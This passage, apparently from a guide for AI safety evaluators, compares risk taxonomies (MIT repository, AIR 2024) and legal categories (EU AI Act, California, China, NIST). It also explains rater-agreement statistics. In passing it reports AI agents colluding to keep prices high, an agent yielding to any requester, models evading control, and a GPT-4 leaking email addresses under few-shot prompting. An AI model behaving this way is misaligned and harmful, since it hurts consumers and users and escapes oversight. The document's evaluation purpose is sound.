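That increase may be only a correction, because the totals in the 2025 table apparently left out the column for multi-agent risks. The document with the highest total, by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, has marks in 20 columns but a total of 19, and a paper on multi-agent risks has one mark but a total of zero. The average share has hardly changed since 2024, when the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that the average framework covered 34% of subdomains.

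These figures measure nominal coverage, because a single mention of a subdomain is enough. They also depend on how finely the list divides risks. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), a paper led by Google DeepMind, covers 2 of the 24 subdomains. *The Ethics of ChatGPT* (2024) also covers two, both of them under socioeconomic and environmental harm. But one of the DeepMind paper's two subdomains is "dangerous capabilities", whose definition includes eight capabilities, from deception to self-proliferation. If each had its own subdomain, the DeepMind paper would cover 9 of 31 subdomains, or 29% instead of 8%, and the ChatGPT paper's share would fall from 8% to 6%.

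Slattery and colleagues conclude that existing lists leave gaps. All of them do, although many are narrow on purpose. Their figures for the rarest subjects are more useful to an evaluator. Only 3% of the documents mention AI welfare and 7% mention multi-agent risks, so an evaluator who starts from almost any other list will probably have no test for either.

### Where the 24 subdomains are broad and where they are narrow

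Subdomain 4.2 groups cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. Like the "weaponization" category in KSAFE-MM, it combines threats that need separate tests, such as malicious code and nerve agents. Subdomain 4.3 is just as mixed, covering scams, students who pass off AI essays as their own, and people who make sexual images to humiliate someone.

Socioeconomic and environmental harm, by contrast, has six subdomains: concentration of power, inequality and worse jobs, the devaluation of human work, competition between developers, failures of governance, and environmental damage.

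The starting taxonomy explains the difference better than how often the risks come up. In the 2025 version, 57% of documents mentioned something in subdomain 4.2, and only 21% mentioned competition between developers, which has its own subdomain. Slattery and colleagues started from Weidinger's taxonomy, which already had four socioeconomic and environmental subcategories, and added competition and governance. Weidinger's taxonomy had nothing on weapons, only a subcategory for code that helps cyberattacks, which they widened to include weapons and mass harm. Their second draft also had a separate subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, but they later dropped it, and 4.2 now covers those weapons too.

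Separating the six socioeconomic subdomains is reasonable, since cutting a data centre's energy use does nothing for people who lose their jobs. The repository's level of detail may be about right for a policy review. It suits model testing poorly, because no set of prompts can measure competition between developers or weak regulation. An evaluator who adopted the 24 subdomains unchanged would have fine categories for several risks that model tests cannot measure, but a single category covering both malware and nuclear weapons.

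The list can also become finer when the subject changes, as it did with multi-agent risk. The first version had 23 subdomains, and the 2025 version added a 24th for interactions between AI systems. By then the researchers had included a long paper on the subject by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. The addition makes sense for testing, since a tester has to run several agents together to find failures that none of them would show alone.

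The domains overlap, but the reviewer gives each entry only the category they think most relevant. Disinformation written with AI could go under misinformation or malicious actors, but the definitions put deliberate falsehoods under malicious actors. This partly explains why misinformation has only 4% of the entries, so the low figure is not good evidence of neglect. The causal taxonomy handles overlap differently, putting entries that fit both "before deployment" and "after deployment" under "other". Allowing two labels per entry would have recorded the overlap in both cases, but the totals would no longer add up to 100%.

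### How AIR 2024 reached 314 categories

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) builds its taxonomy from the bottom up, using eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The company documents are mostly acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. The researchers read every line and recorded each risk that the text named. These risks became 314 leaf categories, which the researchers grouped under 45 broader headings, then grouped those under 16, and those under four.

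A taxonomy that combines company policies becomes fine-grained almost automatically. OpenAI's policy restricts tailored legal, medical and financial advice without review by a professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models covers the same three fields but also mentions accounting and government services, so the taxonomy gains two more lowest-level categories. The researchers merged different wordings of the same prohibition, but a risk that appears in only one policy still becomes a category for every company.

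Harassment, for example, has 11 leaves, including bullying, intimidation, shaming, humiliation, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). No company's policy names more than six of them. Doxxing deserves its own category because testing for it requires personal data and the remedy involves protecting that data. But it is hard to think of a prompt that would test for shaming and not for humiliation. Many lists of near-synonyms in legal documents are similarly hard to separate, because the drafter wants to leave no loophole and has no reason to care whether two words describe different failures.

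Some of the leaves under "celebrating suffering" are more useful. Mistral's terms prohibit denying well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust, and two Chinese companies prohibit whitewashing wars of aggression. A tester would need different historical knowledge to write prompts for each, and a model could easily refuse one and not the other.

Much of the taxonomy's detail comes from combining lists. For privacy, the researchers combined every kind of violation with every type of sensitive data, which produced 72 leaves. For discrimination, they combined three kinds of discriminatory activity with 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability, which produced 60. These 132 leaves make up 42% of the taxonomy. Labelling the activity and the characteristic separately would record the same information about discrimination with 23 labels. The researchers note that companies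 do not usually try to address each of the 72 privacy risks separately.

They also argue that the many taxonomies with fewer than 50 categories would benefit from more depth, because policies that agree on a broad heading may disagree about what it includes. For example, every company in the study prohibits harassment, but the companies name different forms of it. This is a good reason to compare policies using fine categories, but only test results can show whether a model fails differently from one form of harassment to the next.

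### What a union of policies leaves out

A list drawn from acceptable use policies mostly covers things that customers might do, so it can easily miss harms that no customer asked for. None of the 16 second-level headings is for AI systems that pursue their own goals, environmental damage or interactions between AI agents, although one third-level heading covers the unsafe autonomous operation of systems.

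The choice of documents contributed to these gaps. The researchers left out responsible scaling policies, in which companies say which dangerous capabilities would lead them to hold back a model. They wanted to compare what companies legally prohibit with what governments prohibit, and scaling policies do not prohibit customers from doing anything. The exclusion is sensible for that comparison, but it leaves someone building a safety test without the company documents most concerned with catastrophic risk. Government documents alone would not have filled the gap, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that multi-agent and environmental risks are among the subjects governance documents cover least.

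MIT's 2025 table allows a rough comparison between how finely a taxonomy divides risks and how many kinds of risk it covers. The table identifies documents only by first author and year, but two rows appear to be AIR 2024 and AILuminate. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. AILuminate's 12 hazards cover 6, and AIR 2024's 314 leaf categories cover 11, none of them under misinformation or AI system safety. AIR 2024 thus has about 26 times as many leaf categories as AILuminate but covers fewer than twice as many subdomains.

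A union also combines rules that contradict each other. Chinese policies name "subverting state power" as a risk, and the researchers say that requiring companies to avoid some of these risks amounts to censorship. A chatbot that helps a user criticise the government could fail that category while doing what a tester in another country wants. Including its result in an overall score would make the score harder to interpret in both countries.

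A list built from policies can also become outdated when those policies change. Four of the lowest-level categories in AIR 2024, all about workers, come from one passage in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and no company policy or other regulation in the study covers them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The harm to workers is as real as before, but a company that used AIR 2024 only to check its legal duties would now have four categories based on a rule that is no longer in force.

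### Three risks in both lists

Three invented cases make the differences easier to see. The placements follow the published definitions, and another reader might choose differently.

- **Malware.** A user asks a chatbot to write a program that steals passwords.
- **Workplace surveillance.** An employer uses an AI system to monitor its staff all day.
- **Price collusion.** Two shops let AI agents set their prices, and the agents learn to keep them high, although neither shop asked for this.

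| Case | MIT subdomain | MIT causal labels | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Human, intentional, after deployment | "Malware", a leaf under security risks |
| Workplace surveillance | Inequality and decline in employment quality | Human, intentional, after deployment | "Encourage undue worker surveillance", a leaf under economic harm |
| Price collusion | Multi-agent risks | AI, unintentional, after deployment | "Unfair market practices", a third-level heading |

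The MIT subdomain groups the malware case with much more serious ones, which makes it easy to overlook. AIR 2024 gives malware its own category but doesn't label who intended it. Malicious code that an agent wrote without being asked would fall in the same category as code a criminal requested, although a filter on users' requests could stop only the criminal's. MIT's causal labels would separate the two.

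Workplace surveillance has no obvious place in the MIT list. It could go under inequality and employment quality, because it makes jobs worse, but it could also go under privacy or large-scale surveillance. Each entry gets only one subdomain, so anyone who looked under the other two would not find it. AIR 2024 has a category for exactly this problem, but the category is hard to test because its wording comes from a general statement of policy and does not specify how much monitoring is "undue" or what a model would have to do to encourage it.

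Price collusion is the only one of the three for which the MIT list describes the mechanism better. But the list's category of multi-agent risks also includes conflict and failures to coordinate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, so a remedy for it could make failures to coordinate worse, and vice versa. The heading in AIR 2024 describes the outcome and doesn't mention agents. A tester who followed it would probably ask a chatbot for advice on fixing prices and never run two agents together, so the model could pass while the agents went on colluding.

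The malware and surveillance cases have identical causal labels, although they have almost nothing else in common. That combination was the most common in the 2025 version, with 18% of entries. Evaluators can use the causal taxonomy to divide a subject they have already chosen, but not to choose the subject.

### Using the two together

For most evaluators, the MIT list is a better place to start than AIR 2024, which is more useful for detail. The MIT list's 24 subdomains are few enough to go through in an afternoon, and the evaluator can decide whether to test each one with prompts, test it in some other way or leave it to somebody else. Recording the reason for each omission is more important than covering all 24.

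The evaluator can then look for useful divisions within each remaining subdomain. Subdomain 4.2 needs at least one category for cyberattacks and one for each main type of weapon. AIR 2024 can supply candidate categories for harassment, fraud and other misuse, but the evaluator should merge leaves that would lead to the same prompts and the same remedy. The evaluator should also turn repeated combinations, such as those for discrimination, into facets. AIR 2024 is much less useful for misaligned goals and multi-agent risks, for which the MIT database's individual entries and their source papers are better.

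An evaluator who only wants to know whether a product enforces its own usage policy could reasonably start from AIR 2024 instead. The subjects it lacks matter less for this purpose, and wording close to the policy is an advantage.

Evaluators should record the version of whichever list they use first. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) adds more frameworks, and the AIR 2024 taxonomy was also meant to be revised as policies changed. An unchanged test that covered all 23 MIT subdomains in 2024 would have covered 23 of 24 a year later.

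## Working with the risk categories set by law and company policy

An evaluator who borrows a research taxonomy can merge its categories or leave some out. A company has much less freedom with a legal category, which may determine whether it can sell a product, what it must document and whether it risks a fine. Company policies fall in between, because developers write their own categories and can rewrite them, as OpenAI did in 2025.

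### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, from standards, whose content someone settles later, case by case. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterwards. People's conduct is also more likely to match a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

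Lawmakers write a definition once, but someone has to interpret it every time it is applied. Suppose a precise definition of fraud costs €500,000 to draft and €1,000 to apply to each product, while a vague one costs €100,000 to draft and €5,000 to apply. The precise definition is cheaper overall once there are more than 100 products to check. Safety tests often involve thousands of responses, so precise definitions should usually be worth the extra drafting cost there, but they might not be for a category like catastrophe, which a regulator may apply only twice in a decade.

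Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A ban on all AI-generated images of real people would be a coarse rule, and a law with 50 headings that each prohibit "unreasonable" conduct would be a fine-grained set of standards. AIR 2024's leaf category for "undue" worker surveillance is narrow in subject but still a standard. Splitting a category makes it easier to apply only if someone also settles what the parts mean.

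A precise boundary also shows companies how close to it they can go. If special duties begin at a certain amount of computing power, a developer can train a model with slightly less. Weak enforcement makes this worse. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that when a state fails to enforce a rule, companies get a fairly clear signal that they can break it. The signal is less clear when a state fails to enforce a standard, so some companies may still comply.

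Standards have a different weakness. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that watches what companies do before deciding what to require. Companies that are large relative to their market can then act strategically to influence the requirement, which they cannot do with a rule fixed beforehand. The result is theoretical but relevant to advanced AI, where a few developers produce most of the evidence about which precautions are practical.

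### The EU's prohibited and high-risk categories

The EU AI Act contains both rules and standards, sometimes within one sentence. Article 5 now prohibits ten practices, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Eight were in the original 2024 Act, including social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases. The July 2026 amendments added two more, one for AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one for those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions come into force on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

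Some of the prohibitions are precisely defined. An employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but this prohibition does not cover a shop that uses the same software on its customers. The ban on manipulation is much less precise, because it depends on whether a technique "materially" distorts someone's behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause "significant" harm.

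The new ban on sexual images shows how much detail one category can need. Editing an image does not count as manipulation if the edit neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. A provider, the company that supplies the system, breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such images, or if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, breaks the ban only by using the system to make such images.

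Testers can check whether the safeguards recognise the boundary in this definition by using pairs of prompts that differ only in how much of the body they would expose. They can also repeat attempts to see whether a failure is reproducible. But prompting alone cannot establish whether the safeguards are reasonable. The category combines a rule about images with a standard about precautions, so a failure rate is evidence about compliance but does not settle it.

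High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A system can become high-risk through EU product-safety law, for example as a safety component of a machine, or through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
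- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The amendments postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. Annex III names particular uses within each of its eight areas. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. Software that puts job applications into a standard format may therefore be exempt even though it is used in employment, while software that ranks the applicants is high-risk.

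Categories based on intended use fit AI agents badly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and proposed to deliver products in person. Running a small shop is not in any of the Act's eight high-risk areas. If somebody used the same agent to choose whom to hire, it would fall under employment, though its tendency to give in to whoever asks would be the same. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Testers who want to know how an agent fails will need categories that the Act does not supply.

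### How many systems people cannot classify

The German organisation appliedAI tried to sort real systems into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act while the law was still being negotiated. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) counts 106 systems in this first batch.

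According to the online introduction to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, missing information about some systems contributed to the unclear results, so that 40% doesn't measure ambiguity in the law alone. Better definitions would not help classify poorly described systems. The 2023 analysis also predates the exemption in Article 6(3), which might have resolved some doubtful cases and created others.

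A larger study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final Act to classify 628 German AI startups from their websites and product materials. A language model sorted the startups first, and legal experts reviewed its work. The study could not classify 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, it classified 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 (26.3%) as having a duty to tell people about their use of AI, and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk. It found no prohibited systems.

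The two studies do not show that the law became almost four times clearer, because the first classified individual systems, most of them industrial, and the second classified each startup by its riskiest use. This difference in units also affects the second study's main finding. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI *applications* would be high-risk, and appliedAI Institute concludes that this estimate does not apply to German startups. But the 628 startups had 2,451 uses of AI. If each high-risk startup had only one high-risk use, about 6% of uses would be high-risk, which is near the bottom of the Commission's range. The true share may be higher, but the published summary of startups cannot show that the estimate was wrong.

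In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied where people have difficulty applying the Act's classification rules. They turned the rules into an online questionnaire and gave it to 78 practitioners at a company with more than 100,000 employees. Eleven used it on a system of their own while the researchers watched, and the other 67 worked alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about whether other EU product laws required an outside body to assess their system. Answering it in principle requires knowledge of 20 separate laws.

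"Safety component" was one of the hardest terms, partly because the Machinery Regulation defines it differently. An engineer who knew the older definition could misclassify a system without noticing. Participants also had trouble with the prohibited practices. The question was about a system's intended use, but several participants thought about how someone might misuse their system and often misclassified it as a result. Safety testers are particularly likely to make this mistake, since thinking about misuse is their job.

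The study mainly recorded difficulty and confidence, so it does not provide an error rate for the Act's categories. It also shows that the four risk levels can overlap. A high-risk system that talks to people also has transparency duties, so Schnitzer and colleagues had to let their tool return both answers.

Later guidance deals with some of these problems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the main concepts and give practical examples. The July amendments also clarified the definition of "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. An AI system that adjusts a building's heating for comfort has no such purpose. But the definition still includes components whose failure would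 endanger people, so the same system in a hospital ward could be harder to classify.

### Systemic risk: a definition, a short list and an open search

The AI Act sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, based on the concept of systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is too broad for a developer to build a test from.

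The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes the concept more concrete. Developers who sign this voluntary code must always assess four specified risks:

- **CBRN:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** help with large or sophisticated cyberattacks.
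- **Harmful manipulation:** the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale.

Developers must also search for other systemic risks. As a starting point, the Code lists five broad types of risk, which match the areas of harm in the Act's definition, and gives examples such as threats to critical infrastructure, privacy and democratic processes. The developer lists the risks its model might pose, analyses them and decides which are systemic. This search handles unforeseen risks better than a category called "other", because it requires someone to look for them. Its weakness is that the developer decides which risks to add, and each one means more work for it.

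The Act's definition of systemic risk also gives developers an argument for adding very little. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to its requirement that the risk be specific to the most advanced models, because discrimination and false information from ordinary models can also cause widespread disruption. Under this requirement, a developer could leave out discrimination, however many people it affected, because weaker models also discriminate. Hacker and colleagues instead propose judging a risk by how large the damage is, whether it harms society collectively, whether it can be reversed, and how far failures can spread through connected systems.

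They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lists four systemic risks without defining the term. These are illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Both lists contain four "systemic risks", but they have hardly any categories in common. A company that builds an advanced model into a very large social network may have to work with both, and a report on "all four systemic risks" would be ambiguous unless it named the law.

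To decide which models have these duties, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warns that such thresholds depend on a particular way of improving models. Developers had begun to improve results by letting models do more computation when answering, which a count of training operations may miss. Caputo accepts that rules need to be specific to mean anything, but argues that overspecified ones become a trap when the technology changes. The Commission can revise the threshold, so the EU can redo some of the work of making the rule precise later.

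### Twelve risks, 31 risks and a body count

Other governments have written lists for different purposes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, in July 2024. Its 12 risks range from CBRN information to intellectual property, environmental impacts and "confabulation", its term for confidently stated falsehoods. The list mixes harms, causes and areas of law, as MM-SafetyBench does. This mixing matters less in a guide than in a test, because considering an overlapping risk twice wastes some of an organisation's time but does not distort a score.

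China's approach is much closer to a test specification. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, was developed from a 2024 technical document called TC260-003. That document lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group in TC260-003 | Risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 |
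| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 |
| Infringement of other people's rights | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services | 2 | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, but the set must contain at least 2,000, so the developer can choose how to distribute the other 870. Quotas like these prevent a developer from claiming to cover a risk with a single question. They also reveal their writers' priorities, since the set must include at least 50 questions on incitement to subvert state power but only 20 on violations of privacy.

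The passing score undoes some of this protection. Evaluators draw a sample of at least 1,000 questions from the whole set, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a set of 2,000, the 50 questions about one risk make up 2.5%. A chatbot could fail all of them and score about 97.5% if it answered everything else acceptably. The quota ensures that a developer prepares questions about each risk, but not that the chatbot handles each risk well.

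California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The act defines this category by the size of the harm and how it happens. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

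The definition's numbers are easier to apply after a disaster than before one, because beforehand a developer has to predict how many people an incident might hurt. The threshold also applies to a single incident, so it would not be met if a model helped 60 poisoners who each killed one person in separate incidents, even though the total death toll would exceed it. An assessor who looked only for catastrophic risk as California defines it could miss a model that was useful to many people committing separate, smaller killings.

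### Where the lists disagree

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's 2023 policy for dangerous capabilities, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced them with three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also created a second tier, called research categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The company said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

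| Risk | EU Code of Practice | NIST AI 600-1 | California | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN | Tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN | Part of CBRN | Research category |
| Cyberattacks | Specified risk | Information security | Only without meaningful human oversight | Tracked category |
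| Manipulation | Specified risk | Partly under information integrity | Absent | No category |
| Loss of control | Specified risk | No category of its own | Evading control | Partly under self-improvement and research categories |

OpenAI dropped persuasion three months before the EU's Code made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks. A developer that organised all its tests by OpenAI's new categories would therefore have needed another set of tests for the Code. All four lists include cyberattacks, but a test result that is valid for one list may not be valid for another. California's category covers only attacks in which the model acts largely on its own, so a test in which a human hacker asks the model for help does not address it.

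### Is CBRN one category or four?

CBRN is a good test of whether broad legal categories lead to broad testing. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons share a label because they can all cause mass casualties and because governments have long planned for them together, but they have much less in common as testing problems. A virologist cannot write good questions about uranium enrichment, and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about one subject may be of little help with the other.

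Developers have tested the four parts of CBRN very unevenly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, uses CBRN as a heading, but the company's own tests were mainly about biology. Anthropic gave biological weapons priority over chemical ones and ran no internal evaluations specific to chemical risks. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and did not publish the results. Readers of the card could therefore examine Anthropic's evidence only for biological risks.

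It makes sense to start with biology, because a pathogen can spread far beyond the people it first infects, while a nuclear weapon requires materials and facilities that a chatbot cannot provide. But risk depends on likelihood as well as severity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to cause mass casualties with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s, then killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo with sarin, a chemical weapon. Tests of biology alone would not show whether a model made a chemical attack easier.

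Whether testing mainly biology satisfies the law depends on what a regulator accepts as adequate. California's definition joins the four kinds of weapon with "or", so expert-level help with any of them can meet it. Neither that law nor the EU's Code sets a minimum number of tests for each kind. A developer that tests mainly biology can therefore truthfully say it has assessed CBRN risk, but a regulator could reasonably find the assessment incomplete. If the developer has tested only biology, its nominal coverage is 100% when CBRN counts as one category and 25% when it counts as four.

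When OpenAI regrouped its categories and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research tier, readers could see part of this imbalance, which the old heading had concealed: these capabilities received less attention. The heading "Biological and chemical" can still hide a gap. The capability tests under that heading in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5 are nearly all about biology, with questions on subjects such as virology experiments and laboratory protocols.

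Under the rule for splitting, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks should be reported separately. A developer can keep CBRN as the legal heading and list four results beneath it, including "not tested" or "tested by a government agency, results confidential" where necessary. This would take almost no extra work, and it would prevent a reassuring result in biology from being read as a result for the other three. The four areas don't need equal numbers of tests, because there may be good reasons to spend most of the effort on biology.

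### Getting from a legal category to a measurement

Even a legal category that isn't split into subcategories can leave testers to work out most of how to test it. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, complain that legal requirements such as "accuracy" and "robustness" are too abstract to test directly. Eticas, their auditing firm, uses 70 subcategories, and their paper traces one of them, leaks of personal information, from the legal text to a grade.

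Researchers put email addresses in the context of an early version of GPT-4 and checked whether it would reveal them. It revealed none when asked directly. After the researchers included one example of a model disclosing such information, it revealed them in 51% of trials, and after they included three, in 84%. Eticas rates these published results 1, 4 and 5 on its severity scale and gives the model an E, its lowest grade.

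None of those cut-off points comes from a law. Eticas sets the threshold for its highest severity at 60% for this kind of leak, but at 30% when a model reveals personal data it memorised in training, because the affected person may not know the model has the data. That distinction is sensible, but another auditor could choose different numbers and give the same model a better grade. In Kaplow's terms, lawmakers have issued a standard and a private company has turned it into a rule. The auditor now has to make the standard precise, and may keep the details confidential. Eticas discloses all its thresholds for this example but withholds most of the others.

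Galdon Clavell and colleagues map this one risk to seven outside frameworks and present the result as evidence for all of them at the conceptual level, but some matches are closer than others. They call the risk an exact match for a subdomain of MIT's AI Risk Repository, a close match for "data privacy" in NIST AI 600-1, and only a narrow match for the AI Act's provision on confidentiality attacks. A good result would support a claim about leaked email addresses in all seven cases, but it would not show that a system had met the Act's whole cybersecurity requirement, which also covers attacks that corrupt training data or cause a model to make mistakes.

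### What governance documents cover

The lists discussed so far are a small part of what governments have written about AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* compares more than 1,000 laws, proposals, standards and similar documents with the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, using a snapshot from 23 March 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A language model rates how well each document covers each subdomain.

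| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The second entry on the left is probably wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model tends to overstate coverage when a document uses governance language, as nearly all of these do. The initiative's earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, goes further and states that the model interprets "governance failure" too poorly to support the high ranking. A law that creates an oversight board is an attempt at governance, but a careless reader could mistake it for a discussion of how governance fails.

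The right-hand column is more believable, because a classifier that credits too much should make neglected subjects look better covered than they are. But there is still little evidence that the classifier works. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* summarises a pilot study that compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents. A systematic validation study was still under way for the 2026 version.

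Most of the documents are also American, written in English and proposed at the federal level. Many are proposals, not laws in force, so a well-covered subject may be one that American legislators often write bills about. The map doesn't show which duties a developer has, but it suggests that someone who builds a test suite entirely from government documents will find plenty of material on security and privacy and very little on interactions between AI agents.

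## Writing categories that different raters apply the same way

A score for phishing means little if one rater files a prompt under phishing and another files the same prompt under hacking. Some evidence supports critics of fine taxonomies, who expect such disagreements to grow with the number of categories. But people also apply some broad categories less consistently than narrow ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

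The percentage of items on which raters agree can mislead, because raters who guess also agree some of the time. Two raters who each mark a random 90% of responses "safe" will agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Expected agreement is the agreement that chance alone would produce. To calculate it, we multiply the share of items the first rater puts in each category by the second rater's share, then add the products. For the two guessers, that gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so their kappa is about 0, while perfect agreement would give 1.

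Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items. On an ordered scale such as severity, it can count two close ratings as a smaller disagreement than two distant ones.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With K categories, its estimate is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all categories, divided by K − 1, where *p* is the average share of items that the raters put in a category. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 because kappa can be low when nearly all items belong to one category, even if raters rarely disagree.

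Suppose two raters check 1,000 conversations for a rare harm. Both flag the same five, and each flags another five that the other does not. They agree on 99% of the conversations, and AC1 is also 0.99, but kappa is only 0.49. Kappa is lower because they agreed on just 5 of the 15 conversations that either of them flagged, which is what matters to someone looking for the harm. Splitting a category makes each part rarer, so the choice of statistic matters more in a fine taxonomy.

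Klaus Krippendorff's usual thresholds for alpha are 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. For kappa, many researchers use a scale by Landis and Koch (1977), on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". AC1 has no equally established scale, so people often use this one too. But AC1 tends to be higher than kappa when one category dominates, which makes the same label easier to reach. All these cut-offs are conventions, and a test used to decide whether to release a model may need a stricter one.

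### When merging categories helps

An invented example shows how merging categories can affect kappa. Two raters, Ana and Ben, each sort the same 100 prompts into phishing, impersonation and hacking. The rows show Ana's labels and the columns show Ben's.

| | Phishing | Impersonation | Hacking | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing** | 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| **Impersonation** | 15 | 20 | 0 | 35 |
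| **Hacking** | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| **Ben's total** | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

Two raters agree on 60 of 100 prompts. Expected agreement is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.39. Of their 40 disagreements, 30 are between phishing and impersonation. If the tester merges those two categories into "fraud", observed agreement rises to 0.90. Expected agreement also rises, to 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, but kappa still rises to 0.73.

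Now suppose Ana and Ben can always tell phishing from impersonation but often confuse impersonation with hacking, perhaps because some prompts involve logging in to a stolen account.

| | Phishing | Impersonation | Hacking | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phishing** | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Impersonation** | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Hacking** | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Ben's total** | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |

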